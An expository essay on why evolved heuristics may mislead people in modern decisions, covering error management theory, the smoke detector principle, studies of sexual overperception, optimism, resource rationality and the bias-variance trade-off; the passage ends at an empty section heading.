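# Why evolved heuristics can mislead people in complex modern decisions

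## Heuristics, biases and what it means to say they evolved

A heuristic is a rule for judging or choosing that ignores part of the available information. People use such rules constantly, for example to guess which of two towns is larger or how far away a hill is. Psychologists have studied for half a century when these rules work well and when they mislead people. Evolutionary psychologists argue that survival problems faced by human ancestors shaped many of these rules, or the mental capacities behind them, and that some of the rules mislead people today because the problems have changed.

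A person walking through tall grass hears a rustle, which could be a large cat or the wind, and must decide whether to run before finding out. The rustle is a cue, an observable sign of something that can't be observed directly. "Run when the grass moves" is a heuristic, a rule that ignores information such as the strength of the wind, the time of day and how often anyone has met a cat in that field. The walker is also acting under uncertainty, which means not fully knowing the possible outcomes or their probabilities. A gambler at a fair roulette wheel knows both, and so faces risk instead.

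A false alarm is a response to a danger or opportunity that is not there, such as running from the wind. A miss is a failure to respond to one that is there, such as staying put while a cat approaches. As long as wind and cats sound alike, nobody can eliminate both errors, because people who run at fainter sounds will miss fewer cats but flee more often from nothing. Hopkin's *Superstitious Behavior Makes Evolutionary Sense* describes an animal that hears movement in the grass, which could mean a predator, and noise in the trees, which is probably the wind. Because the animal cannot always tell the two sounds apart, it learns to bolt at the trees as well. Hopkin calls this essentially a superstition, but it may still be a good policy, depending on the consequences of each error.

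A bias is a systematic departure, in one direction, from a stated standard of correct belief or choice. Someone who guesses distances badly, sometimes too long and sometimes too short, makes errors but has no bias. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) give an example of bias in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. People judge how far away an object is partly by how sharply they see it. This rule has some validity because more distant objects in any one scene do look less sharp. But in haze, when everything looks blurred, people often overestimate distances, and on very clear days they often underestimate them. The same rule produces both accurate judgments and errors, and the direction of the errors depends on the weather.

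A tape measure can show whether someone has misjudged a distance, but it is harder to say whether the walker in the grass is making a mistake. If nine rustles in ten are wind, running every time is a poor way to guess whether a cat is there, but it may still be a sensible choice. McKay and Efferson insist on this difference between a bias in belief and a bias in behaviour. A walker who correctly thinks a rustle is probably wind may run anyway, and so may one who overestimates the number of cats, but only the second has a false belief.

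### What makes a judgement good

In *The roots of rationality*, Bhui, Dorst and colleagues distinguish three standards for judging how people think and act. Epistemic rationality means holding accurate beliefs about the world, and instrumental rationality means choosing what best serves one's own goals. B-rationality, the biologist's standard, rates behaviour by its effect on fitness, which is success in leaving descendants and the only thing that counts in natural selection. The three standards usually agree. A walker who rightly believes that a dangerous cat is near, and who wants to live, runs, and may go on to have children. Haselton, Bryant and colleagues (2009) argue in *Adaptive rationality* that truth matters to evolution only so far as it helps survival and reproduction, but they concede that an organism could not get by on false inferences alone.

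In the case of food aversion, the standards of truth, fitness and a person's own goals can lead to different judgements. Humans and other animals reliably come to avoid a food after a single bout of sickness that followed eating it, and Haselton and colleagues argue that this habit can be beneficial even when something else caused the sickness. A woman might eat mussels at lunch, fall ill that night with a virus she caught from her child, and be unable to face mussels again. By the standard of truth, her aversion is a mistake, because the mussels were fine. By the standard of fitness, the disposition to form such aversions may be excellent where other food is plentiful, because avoiding a harmless food does little harm and going back to a poisonous one could kill. The balance would be different in a famine. Whether the aversion serves her own goals depends on what they are. She loses something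 if she loved mussels, much more if she cooks them for a living, and nothing if she never cared for them. The standard of truth applies to her one judgement about these mussels, while the argument from fitness concerns a disposition and its results over many meals and many lives.

A strategy that maximises a countable payoff, such as food or money, may also fail to maximise fitness, because fitness can be a nonlinear function of expected payoffs (Johnson et al., 2013). Suppose that a bird needs ten units of food to survive the night. One bush offers six units for certain. Another offers ten units with a probability of 0.4 and nothing otherwise, an average of four. The first bush offers more food on average, but a bird that chooses it will certainly die. The second gives the bird a 40 per cent chance of survival. An observer who took average food as the standard would be right, by that standard,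 to record a bias towards gambling, even though gambling is the bird's only way to survive. Philosophers and psychologists still dispute which standard should prevail in such conflicts.

### Simon's problem and two answers to it

Modern work on heuristics goes back to the American social scientist Herbert Simon, who in the 1950s attacked economists' assumption that people choose with complete information and unlimited powers of calculation. Simon's alternative, bounded rationality, is the rational behaviour possible for creatures with the information and computing power they actually have, in the environments where they live. Chess was one of Simon's examples, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. To calculate the game exactly, a player would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe, and there is little reason to expect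 everyday problems to be easier. Simon proposed that people often "satisfice": they set a threshold for what is good enough and take the first option that meets it. A flat-hunter, for example, might sign for the first place under a certain rent and within half an hour of work. This left open how well such shortcuts serve people, and two research traditions took opposing approaches to that question.

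In the 1970s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave people problems that probability theory can answer, looked for errors that leaned one way, and inferred from them what rules people were following. One such rule is representativeness, or judging how likely something is to belong to a class by how closely it resembles that class. Told that Steve is shy, tidy and has "a passion for detail", people rate him a likely librarian and forget that there are many more farmers than librarians. They neglect the base rate, which is how common something is in a population before any evidence about the individual case. In a sharper test, Tversky and Kahneman gave people short personality sketches and asked how probable it was that each described an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some people were told that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the reverse.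 Because both groups had the same evidence from each sketch, the first group's odds should have been about 5.4 times the second's (7/3 divided by 3/7). Both groups gave essentially the same probabilities. People given no sketch used the base rates correctly, which suggests that the others ignored the base rates because they were judging by resemblance. Tversky and Kahneman also described availability, or judging how frequent something is by how easily instances come to mind, and anchoring, or starting from an initial value and adjusting it too little. They called such rules "quite useful" in general and did not think people would be better off without them.

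In the 1990s, the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his collaborators began studying heuristics by looking at where they succeed. They write each heuristic as an exact procedure, with rules for searching, stopping and deciding, so that a computer can run it. One example is take-the-best, which can be used to choose the larger of two cities. A person using it looks first at the cue with the highest cue validity, meaning the one that most often points to the right answer when it points to one at all. Having a team in the top football league might be such a cue. If only one city has a team, the person chooses that city and ignores the remaining cues. If both or neither have one, the person tries the next best cue, and guesses if no cue separates the cities. Gigerenzer's school studies which environments each rule does well in, and calls a good fit between rule and environment ecological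 rationality. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, hold that a biased mind can handle uncertainty better than an unbiased one that relies on more resource-intensive, general-purpose strategies. They base this claim on tests in which simple rules sometimes beat complex ones. Gigerenzer, Reb and Luan, in *Smart heuristics for individuals, teams, and organizations*, extend the programme to firms and other organisations, where in their view most decisions involve uncertainty and few involve calculable risk.

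Both schools accept that heuristics are biased. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they disagree over whether a bias is necessarily a sign of irrationality, although Kahneman and Tversky thought the dispute was only about terms.

### Adaptations, by-products and learned rules

Neither programme depends on an evolutionary explanation. Tversky and Kahneman attribute availability to "lifelong experience". People learn from it that instances of large classes come to mind faster than instances of small ones, and make use of this. An evolutionary account has to add more than the observation that the mind evolved. *Biases in social judgment* (2003), itself a work of evolutionary psychology, acknowledges that we cannot infer the mechanisms of human cognition just from the premise that it evolved. Evolutionary theorists disagree widely about these mechanisms, above all about whether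 selection produced many specialised ones or a few general ones.

An adaptation is a trait that spread because it raised fitness in past environments. Rapid food aversion is a plausible example. A by-product is a trait that came along with an adaptation without being selected for itself. Hindsight bias may be one. People who have learned how an event turned out tend to remember having given that outcome a higher probability than they really did. Haselton and colleagues treat this as a side effect of updating memory with new information. On this account, the updating is useful because it keeps knowledge current, and the bias could have arisen even if misremembering old forecasts never helped anybody.

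The ancestral environment of a trait is the set of recurring conditions under which selection acted on it. These conditions differ from trait to trait, so no single place and date, such as an African grassland some hundred thousand years ago, applies to all of them. Many other animals also form food aversions, so the conditions that explain these aversions are presumably far older than our species. If selection produced a capacity for keeping track of favours among people who are not relatives, it would have done so much later, in human groups.

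A rule can also have an evolved basis without being inborn. Ducking when something looms up is perhaps inborn, since people do it without being taught. Suppose, though, that a German student is asked whether San Diego or San Antonio has more inhabitants, has heard only of San Diego, and picks it. The student is using the recognition heuristic, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein (2011), in *The recognition heuristic*, describe as exploiting the basic psychological capacity for recognition. That capacity may well be an adaptation, because an animal that could not tell familiar faces or plants from strange ones would fare badly. But no ancestor had to compare the populations of cities like these. The student learned the names from films and newspapers, and may also have learned from experience that famous places tend to be big. People call both ducking and the recognition heuristic "evolved heuristics",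 but evidence that recognition memory evolved does not show that the rule for using it did.

### The claim in four premises

With these distinctions in place, the claim that evolved heuristics mislead people in modern decisions comes to the following, for any given tendency of judgement:

1. Natural selection shaped the tendency, either directly or by shaping the capacities on which it draws.
2. The tendency worked because of particular features of past environments.
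3. Some of those features are gone.
4. People still rely on the tendency.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. Selection may have played no special part. In *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020) consider evolved bias alongside two other possible sources of harmful choices: present-day incentives that penalize some errors more than others, and copying the majority. Selection may also have shaped a tendency that would be useful in almost any environment, in which case the loss of the old environment doesn't explain why it misleads people now. The relevant features of that environment may also have survived; haze, for example, still blurs distant hills. And people may stop using a rule where it fails them, as pilots learn to trust their instruments over their eyes in fog.

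The claim holds only if all four premises are true, so it is less likely to be true than any one of them. If each premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true of a particular tendency, and the four are independent, the whole claim has about a 41 per cent chance of being true of it.

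## Why frequent false alarms can be the best policy

Whether the walker in the grass should run from every rustle depends on how much the walker loses by running, how much harm an attack would do and how likely it is that a cat made the sound.

### The response threshold

Suppose that running away always works. Anyone who runs then pays the same cost, R, whether or not there was a predator. Anyone who stays pays nothing if the noise was the wind and a much larger cost, H, if it was a predator. If p is the probability of a predator, staying costs p × H on average, so running is cheaper whenever R is less than p × H. Dividing both sides by H gives the rule:

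respond when p > R / H

This ratio is the response threshold, the probability of danger above which responding is the better policy. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, imagines a noise that could be a lion, and supposes that fleeing uses 100 calories and an attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000. The threshold is 100 divided by 10,000, so running is the better policy whenever the chance of a lion is more than 1 per cent.

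Suppose a person hears 1,000 noises over the years, each with a 5 per cent chance of being a lion. Always fleeing uses 100,000 calories. Never fleeing loses 500,000, all from the 50 or so noises that are lions. Always fleeing therefore loses only a fifth as much, even though about 950 of the 1,000 flights are unnecessary. Someone who could tell every lion from every gust would flee only about 50 times and use 5,000 calories. The cautious person uses the other 95,000 calories because they can't tell the noises apart. As Nesse points out, better information allows fewer false alarms with no loss of safety.

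Nesse also concludes from the lion example that 99 per cent of responses will be false alarms. That is true only of noises exactly at the threshold, where running and staying are equally good choices. Other noises worth running from are more likely to come from a lion, so a smaller share of responses to them are false alarms. That share is 95 per cent for the noises above, and would be 75 per cent if half the noises had a 5 per cent chance of coming from a lion and the other half a 45 per cent chance. The 1 per cent threshold is also correct only if running always works. If running prevented only half of the harm, the threshold would double to 2 per cent.

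The smoke detector principle is named after an alarm that goes off when someone burns toast. False alarms are a nuisance, but missing a fire is a disaster. Nesse applies the idea to the body's defences, such as pain, cough, vomiting and anxiety, and describes panic attacks as emergency responses that occur when there is no danger. If many of these responses are false alarms, or stronger than needed, that helps explain why doctors can often suppress them with drugs without harm. But suppression is sometimes dangerous, as when too much cough medicine after surgery leads to pneumonia.

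### From defences to judgements

Error management theory extends this reasoning from coughs and panic to what people think. Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, proposed that wherever one kind of mistake regularly had worse consequences than the other in ancestral environments, selection favoured a bias towards the less harmful mistake, even if this led to more mistakes overall. The theory covers missed opportunities as well as dangers, so it can predict boldness in some areas of life and timidity in others.

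Haselton and Nettle, in *The Paranoid Optimist* (2006), worked out how much evidence a well-designed creature should demand. Suppose that sticks are nine times as common as snakes, and that jumping away from a stick costs one unit of fitness. A creature glimpses something long and thin. The relevant measure of evidence is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable such a glimpse would be if the thing were a snake than if it were a stick. The creature should jump when this ratio exceeds

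(sticks per snake) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If missing a snake also means a loss of one unit, the ratio must exceed nine, so the creature should need strong evidence before it jumps. If a miss means a loss of ten units, the required ratio falls to 0.9. (Haselton and Nettle give 0.82, but their formula yields 0.9.) If the loss is 50 units, the required ratio is 0.18, and the creature should jump even at a glimpse that is five times more typical of sticks, when the chance that the thing is a snake is about 2 per cent. This is the same response threshold as before, but the calculation separates how common snakes are from how much the glimpse looks like one.

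This reasoning could apply to a system designed by a sensible engineer without describing how people think. The theory also needs evidence that human judgement favours the errors that would have done less harm during our evolution.

### Approaching sounds and sexual interest

Haselton and Nettle review experiments in which the psychologist John Neuhoff used loudspeakers that moved on cables. Listeners heard sounds that grew louder, as the sound of an approaching object does, and matched sounds that faded. They judged the sounds that grew louder to be moving faster, and to be closer when the distance was the same. Neuhoff proposes that getting ready too early for an approaching object does little harm, whereas getting ready too late could mean being struck by it. Because the listeners were judging speed and distance, the bias seems to lie in what people hear, and not only in how quickly they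 get out of the way. But the experiments don't show that selection for early readiness produced it.

The best-known test concerns sex. Haselton and Buss reasoned that an ancestral man who wrongly thought a woman was interested in him lost some time and courtship effort, while one who missed a woman's interest lost a chance to have a child. They therefore predicted that men would overestimate women's interest in sex. They also predicted that women would underestimate men's commitment, because a woman who wrongly believed that a man would stay risked raising a child alone, while one who doubted a committed man only made him prove himself. These losses are inferred from reasoning about the past, and nobody has measured them.

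Intentions are hard to observe, so the researchers compared the estimates with what people reported about their own intentions and about those of others of their own sex. They expected women to understate their own interest in sex, to protect their reputations, and to overstate that of other women, who are rivals. The truth should then lie between the two reports, and an estimate outside that range is probably wrong. An earlier study of 217 undergraduates had found the predicted doubts about men's commitment, but it had no self-reports and asked everyone about men first. In the second study, 289 undergraduates rated, for example, how likely a woman who keeps smiling at a man at a party is to want sex with him. The averages, on a scale from −3 to +3, were as follows.

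| Intention | Estimate by the opposite sex | Estimate by others of the same sex | Own report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's interest in sex | 0.12 | −0.34 | −1.69 |
| Men's interest in sex | 1.01 | 1.29 | 0.54 |
| Men's interest in commitment | −1.27 | −0.99 | 0.55 |
| Women's interest in commitment | 1.29 | 1.17 | 2.04 |

The opposite sex's estimate falls outside the range in the two cases where the theory predicts a bias, and inside it in the other two. This supports the theory, which predicted one of these biases before anyone had looked for it. But the table also gives a reason for doubt. Women rate other women 1.35 points higher than themselves, while men rate women only 0.46 points higher than women rate other women. So most of the gap between men's ratings of women and women's ratings of themselves also appears when women rate other women.

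The researchers also predicted that men would not overestimate their sisters' interest in sex, since a sister is not a potential mate. Men rated their sisters much lower than other women, at −1.03 against 0.02. But women rated their brothers lower than other men by an even larger margin, −0.50 against 1.37, which the theory did not predict. A general reluctance to think of one's siblings as interested in sex would explain both results.

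In *Do Men Overperceive Women's Sexual Interest?* (2015), Carin Perilloux and Robert Kurzban tested whether women's self-reports are too low. Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news service, describes three studies. In the first, 271 men rated how likely it was that a woman who did each of 15 things on a date, such as holding hands or inviting the man back for a drink, was interested in sex. Another 213 women rated what they would mean by the same behaviour, and the men's ratings were higher, as usual. The researchers then asked new participants to guess the women's answers. The men gave much the same ratings as the first group of men, even when they were paid to be accurate, while the women now gave higher ratings, closer to the men's. In the third study, the researchers asked separately what the women had reported and what they had really meant, and both sexes thought the women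 had meant more than they reported. Perilloux and Kurzban took this to imply that men may be about right. The evidence is indirect, since women's guesses about other women could be wrong too, as Haselton and Buss had supposed, but it removes the justification for treating self-reports as the truth.

Later studies reached different conclusions. Chicago Policy Review's *Sexual Adaptation and Miscommunication in the Age of #MeToo* discusses a preregistered study by Murray and colleagues (2017), which concluded that men do overestimate women's intent. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment that changed only the order of the questions. Women reported more interest under the new order, which narrowed the gap to 8 per cent. The researchers guessed that women's under-reporting accounts for about half of the usual gap and men's overestimation for the rest. *New psychology research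 suggests sexual perception is more nuanced than previously thought* (Dolan, 2021) reports on a study that found no overestimation by men and attributed the earlier findings to flawed methods.

Even where the bias appears, something other than the consequences of errors may cause it. In *Sex Differences in Misperceptions of Sexual Interest*, Lee, Sidari and colleagues (2020) had 1,226 speed-daters rate their interest in each partner and the interest they thought the partner had in them. Men tended to overestimate their partners' interest and women to underestimate it. But the difference between the sexes became negligible after the researchers controlled for the raters' own interest and their openness to sex without commitment. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Just Not That Into You*, the researchers suggest that people may assume others think as they do. On that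 account, a man who overestimates a woman's interest is projecting his own, and would do so however much missed opportunities had harmed his ancestors.

### Cautious acts and accurate beliefs

A man who approaches every woman in a bar and is turned down by almost all of them may still be judging his chances correctly, as McKay and Efferson (2010) explain in *The Subtleties of Error Management*. Suppose he knows that 2 per cent of women would welcome him, and that missing an opportunity is so much worse for him than being rejected that a 1 per cent chance is enough to justify an approach. He will approach everyone and be rejected 98 times in 100, even though none of his beliefs are false.

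What people do depends on what they believe and on how strongly they need to believe it before they act. Unequal costs of error change how strong the belief needs to be, and give people no reason to change the belief itself. If one error costs z times as much as the other, someone who wants the best average result should act to avoid the costlier error once its probability exceeds 1/(1 + z). With equal costs that is 50 per cent. It is 33 per cent when one error costs twice as much, 9 per cent when it costs ten times as much, and about 5 per cent at twenty times. The first doubling of the costs lowers the requirement by 17 percentage points, and the doubling from ten to twenty lowers it by only four. A small difference in costs can therefore cause a large change in behaviour with no distortion of belief. (McKay and Efferson's own model lets people choose somewhat erratically, which raises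 these figures but leaves the shape of the curve alone.)

Behaviour is also a poor guide to belief because different beliefs can produce the same behaviour. The man in the bar may be bold because he thinks women are likely to welcome him, that a missed opportunity would be a serious loss, or that rejection would cause him little embarrassment. These beliefs can also combine in many ways, and he may become bolder even as one weakens if another strengthens enough. An observer who sees only his boldness can't tell which combination produced it.

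Expected utility theory, the standard account in which a rational person weighs the value of each outcome by its probability, already implies that people should lean towards the less harmful error. Error management theory adds nothing if it claims only this. McKay and Efferson think its new claim is that selection can favour distorted beliefs because of the behaviour they cause. That claim requires an extra assumption because, other things being equal, nobody can do better than a person with Bayesian beliefs, which take exact account of prior knowledge and all new evidence. Someone who knows exactly when a rolling boulder will arrive can still jump aside two seconds early. Believing that the boulder is closer than it is adds no safety, and would mislead anyone who also wanted to know when it was safe to step back.

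The missing assumption is that something prevents people from having accurate beliefs. If errors in belief are unavoidable, it is better for them to be of the less harmful kind. McKay and Efferson consider two possible obstacles. One is that the mind uses the same general-purpose machinery for many tasks, so improving it for one makes it worse at another. This fits badly with many evolutionary psychologists' view that the mind consists of many specialised parts, each of which selection could have improved separately. The other is that the neural circuitry for accurate belief would take too many resources to build and run. They leave it to others to find out whether either obstacle exists.

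Much of the evidence for the theory shows only that behaviour is biased, not that beliefs are. People cough when nothing threatens their lungs, but this can happen without any misjudgment of the threat. The research on sexual interest is stronger evidence of biased belief, because men and women who watched the same conversations rated the women's intentions differently, and they can't both have drawn the right conclusion from the same evidence. McKay and Efferson suggest, however, that men and women may have had different experiences before the study, and that each sex may have been right to interpret the conversations in light of its own.

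Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, in *The evolution of error* (2013), reply that such obstacles are common. They accept that a person who could accurately estimate probabilities and consequences would manage well with cautious habits alone, such as looking both ways before crossing an empty road. But people can't accurately track how often each error occurs and how much harm it does, especially in lost descendants, and working this out on the spot would be slow and prone to error. A built-in bias might have been faster, used fewer resources, or been easier to evolve because it needed only a small change to existing machinery. Finally, selection improves a trait by small steps, each of which has to be beneficial, so a population may settle on a biased system because every path to a better one leads through something worse.

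These are good reasons to expect shortcuts, but a shortcut needn't involve a false belief. The woman who can't face mussels may know that a virus made her ill. Her aversion is quick, takes little effort, and acts on her appetite without changing what she believes about the mussels. To show that selection distorted a particular belief, defenders of the theory would have to show that distorting it was easier than adding a reflex. Johnson and colleagues list ways this might have happened, but they don't establish that it did for any one bias. Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, make a similar complaint about evolutionary accounts of overconfidence. They hold that biases in cognition can be optimal while biases in outcomes are not, and that theorists have paid too little attention to the difference. They also want an account of how the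 constraints evolved, which would mean studying the mechanisms that produce behaviour as well as its benefits.

### An experiment with unequal stakes

Efferson and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the present consequences of errors from that of an evolved bias in belief, first in a mathematical model and then in the laboratory.

In the model, a woman in a forest must decide whether a long, dark object is a snake or a stick. She takes several looks, and after each one she revises her belief correctly, given how reliable she thinks her eyes are. Call this supposed reliability q. Her bias is that when the object is really a stick, she sees a stick less often than she supposes, with probability q − α instead of q. She doesn't know about α and can't correct for it. The question is whether her belief in a snake will grow, on average, when there is no snake. Efferson and colleagues prove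 that it will if and only if her present belief, p, satisfies

p < α / (2q − 1)

When the right-hand side is 1 or more, the condition holds for any belief short of certainty, and she drifts steadily away from the truth. If she thinks each look is 60 per cent reliable, 2q − 1 is 0.2, and a distortion of 0.2 is enough. She then sees a snake in 60 per cent of her looks at a stick, which is what she would expect from a real snake. If she thinks each look is 90 per cent reliable, the distortion has to reach 0.8, so she would have to mistake sticks for snakes nine times in ten. At that reliability, with a distortion of 0.1, her belief in a snake grows only while it is below one in eight. Above that it tends to fall, so it settles short of the truth but does not keep drifting away from it. (Efferson and colleagues treat 0.1 as the largest distortion possible in this case, though their own definitions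 allow more.) A bias in belief can therefore do little damage, provided that people trust their evidence and keep getting more of it.

In the experiment, 670 people in Zurich guessed whether a hidden state was red or blue. A die roll determined the state, with blue twice as likely as red, and each person received a private hint that was right 60 per cent of the time. In some sessions, a right guess won 3 Swiss francs and a wrong one lost 3. In others, the stakes doubled to 6 francs when the state was red, so missing red cost twice as much as missing blue. With equal stakes, someone who only wants to maximise average winnings should always guess blue, because even after a red hint the chance of red is just 43 per cent. With the higher stakes on red, guessing red is better whenever its chance is above 33 per cent, rather than 50 per cent, so the same person should guess red after every red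 hint. The share of red guesses was 16.9 per cent with equal stakes and 58.8 per cent with the higher stakes on red.

The experiment also tested whether wording could trigger an evolved bias. On one hypothesis, people are too quick to suspect that unseen beings are at work, because ancestors who overlooked a hidden enemy suffered more than those who imagined one. In half of the conditions, the instructions for the red state therefore mentioned an agent, with phrases such as "We will punish you". The other instructions mentioned only a fall in the player's income. The payoffs were the same. If the wording had triggered the bias, people should have guessed red more often, but it had no detectable effect.

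Efferson and colleagues acknowledge that this is a weak test of the hypothesis about unseen beings, because a few words on a computer screen may not be enough to trigger such a bias. They cite another recent study that also failed to find it. The stakes had a clear effect, however, even though one error cost only twice as much as the other. Researchers who want to attribute a cautious choice to the stakes people faced in the distant past must first rule out the effect of the stakes the person faces now.

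### Optimism and overconfidence

People tend to underestimate their chances of bad outcomes and overestimate their chances of good ones, a bias psychologists call unrealistic optimism. Haselton and Nettle explain it as error management. They argue that when failure does little harm and success brings a large benefit, people who overrate their chances will try more often and sometimes succeed. Johnson and colleagues cite a model in which overconfident individuals spread through a population that competes for resources, as long as the resources are valuable compared with the harm from conflict and nobody can be sure how strong a rival is. Overconfident individuals claim resources that stronger but more cautious rivals don't contest.

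The objection about belief and behaviour applies here too. Suppose a venture costs one unit and pays back ten if it succeeds, so it is worth trying when the chance of success is above 10 per cent. A woman who has a 20 per cent chance but puts it at 40 will try, but so would someone who judged it correctly. If her real chance is 6 per cent and she puts it at 12, her optimism leads her into a bad bet. Overestimating helps only people who would otherwise hold back from a good bet, for instance out of timidity. Jefferson (2017), in *Born to be Biased?*, accepts that optimism may make sensible risks easier to take, but argues that the evidence doesn't fit.

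In the standard cases of error management, a perception leads to one particular action. An animal that thinks it sees a predator runs, for example. Optimism can lead to different actions. A man who thinks he is less likely than most to be mugged may carry self-defence spray and avoid dark streets, or he may do nothing because he sees no need. Without knowing which he does, nobody can calculate the harms and benefits of his belief, or tell whether selection would have favoured it.

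Researchers who have linked optimism to action have often found that optimists do less. Jefferson cites a study of an influenza outbreak at a college, in which students who were unrealistically optimistic were also less inclined to take precautions such as washing their hands. This counts against Haselton and Nettle's suggestion that people who are optimistic about their health are really optimistic about their efforts to protect it. There is contrary evidence, including a well-known study of men with HIV in which optimism went with healthier behaviour, though Jefferson has doubts about how it measured optimism. Optimism can also make failure more expensive, because a founder who is sure that a hopeless business will succeed will keep putting money into it.

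Jefferson's strongest evidence is about when optimism rises and falls. People become less optimistic when they expect to have to justify their predictions, and more optimistic about misfortunes whose typical victim they imagine as unlike themselves. A slim non-smoker who pictures heart attack victims as overweight smokers will feel safe. These influences have little to do with the costs of trying and failing, which should matter most according to error management theory. A defender of the theory could answer that optimism responded to costs in the short-term decisions of ancestral life but no longer does so now that people face decisions about pensions and slow diseases. But Haselton and Nettle did not limit their account in this way, and they included success at college among their examples.

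*Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains* (Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) offers new support from a computer model. Two players take turns over a sum of money that doubles at every step. On each turn, a player can take the larger share and end the game, or pass and let the sum grow. If both players were perfectly rational, the first would take immediately, because whoever moves last should take, so the player before should take first, and so on back to the opening move. The simulated players, in a population of 100, reasoned only a few steps ahead and made mistakes. Some players' mistakes went in any direction, some always leaned towards later and richer endings, and some always leaned towards earlier ones. Players tended to copy those who earned more.

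Hopeful players, who leaned towards richer endings, did best. When players erred in 19 per cent of their reasoning steps, the rate that best matched one set of laboratory results, the hopeful players took over the whole population under strong selection. At an error rate of 6 per cent, which matched another set, they made up more than 60 per cent of it. The perfectly rational strategy almost died out. The hopeful players had no real advantage in four-step games, but in eight-step games, where the final sums are far larger, they were the majority at any error rate between 5 and 20 per cent.

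The result shows that a hopeful bias can be an advantage when the gains from continuing are large and the other players are fallible too. The bias may not be one of belief, though. Saponara and colleagues gave each kind of reasoning its own fixed pattern of play, and they concede that a taste for risk might account for the same results. In the model, a player who expects the others to pass would look the same as one who doubts it but likes to gamble, because both would let the money grow.

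## When ignoring information improves accuracy

Error management theory explains why people might accept extra errors when one kind does more harm than the other. Quick rules can also be a good choice when all errors are equally harmful. The usual explanation, which psychologists call the accuracy-effort trade-off, is that people accept a slightly less accurate rule to save time and effort. This implies that someone with unlimited time and effortless access to information would have no use for heuristics.

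### When a rough answer now is better

Suppose a right decision is worth 10 units and a wrong one is worth nothing. A quick rule is right 75 per cent of the time and takes one minute, while a careful comparison is right 85 per cent of the time and takes ten. If a person loses 0.2 units for each minute spent deciding, because they could be doing something else, the quick rule is worth 7.5 − 0.2 = 7.3 units on average and the careful comparison 8.5 − 2 = 6.5. The careful comparison is better only if the person loses less than about 0.11 units per minute. The walker in the grass stands to lose far more than that, because the cat may arrive while the walker is still thinking.

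Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turn this reasoning into a theory of how the mind works. They call a mind resource-rational if it makes the best possible use of its limited time and mental capacity. For a single decision, the best heuristic is the one, among all those the person's brain could carry out, that gives the highest value of

expected value of the result − expected cost of the time and mental resources used

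The cost includes whatever else the person could have done with the same time and attention.

Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) object, in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, that working out when to stop thinking can take more knowledge and calculation than the original problem. Lieder and Griffiths reply that people seldom need to work it out, because evolution, childhood development and learning have already found good rules for most decisions. For example, a flat-hunter might take the first place that is good enough, and Lieder and Griffiths cite a proof that this is the best policy for certain choices in which information is costly. They also judge a heuristic by what evolution and experience have revealed about the environment, which may differ from the actual environment, so a rule can be resource-rational and still fail in a new setting.

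The theory can also show that people think too much. In one kind of experiment, volunteers earn points by repeatedly judging whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right. Waiting makes each answer more reliable but leaves time for fewer answers. Lieder and Griffiths cite an analysis that found people wait longer than would earn them the most points.

Resource rationality is hard to refute, however. When a model's predictions fail, Lieder and Griffiths advise researchers to revise their assumptions about the task or the mind's limits and try again. A researcher with enough freedom to choose those limits could make almost any habit look optimal. Lieder and Griffiths present the theory as a method for building models, not a standard for judging people, and they think it is too early to say how resource-rational people are.

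### Bias, variance and noise

Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that a rule that ignores information can be more accurate than one that uses all of it, even when gathering and processing the information take no time or effort. They call this a less-is-more effect. They mean that beyond some point, more information or calculation makes predictions worse, not that people judge better the less they know.

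Anyone who learns from experience sees only a sample of the world, and a different sample might have led to a different prediction. Imagine a great many people who use the same method, each with their own sample. The method's bias is the gap between their average prediction and the truth. Errors in random directions cancel out in the average, so what remains is a systematic departure from the truth. The method's variance is the average squared distance between the individual predictions and their average. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method can predict. The average squared error is the sum of three parts:

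expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Suppose the normal temperature in a town on a certain date is 15 degrees. One method predicts 13 degrees from every sample, so its bias is 2 degrees and its variance is zero. Another predicts 12 from half the samples and 18 from the other half. Its average is right, so it has no bias, but its variance is 9. Leaving noise aside, the biased method has a squared error of 4 and the unbiased one has 9.

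Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate the problem with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They drew random samples of 30 days and fitted polynomials of various degrees to each sample. A polynomial's degree limits how often its curve can change direction. A curve of degree 3, for example, can turn at most twice. Curves of higher degree matched the 30 days more closely, but curves of degree 4 best predicted the other days. Prediction error increased as the degree rose above or fell below 4.

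Nobody knows the true curve behind London's weather, so Gigerenzer and Brighton also generated temperatures for an imaginary place by adding noise to a curve of degree 3. Curves of degree 1 or 2 could not take the right shape, so they were biased. Curves of degree 3 or more had no bias, but they predicted worse as their degree rose because the more flexible curves fit more of the noise in the 30 observations, which statisticians call overfitting. A curve of degree 2 predicted better than one of degree 10, even though only the degree-10 curve could have matched the true curve exactly.

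Ignoring information can also improve accuracy in police work. *Statistical foundations of ecological rationality* (Brighton, 2020) compares two methods of guessing where a burglar lived, using 15 burglaries the person committed in Baltimore County while living at one address. The simple method takes the average position of the crimes. The complex method assumes that burglars commit fewer crimes the farther they are from home, calculates a probability for every spot on the map, and chooses the most probable. With all 15 crimes, the complex method found the home almost exactly, and the simple one missed by about 1.5 kilometres. With fewer than nine crimes, drawn at random from the 15, the simple method came closer on average. Its bias was large however many crimes it used, but its guesses hardly varied between samples, while the complex method's guesses varied a lot.

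This example covers only one offender, and large samples from the same 15 crimes inevitably resemble one another, which makes variance look smaller as the sample grows. But it shows why the better method depends on how many observations there are.

### Take-the-best, step by step

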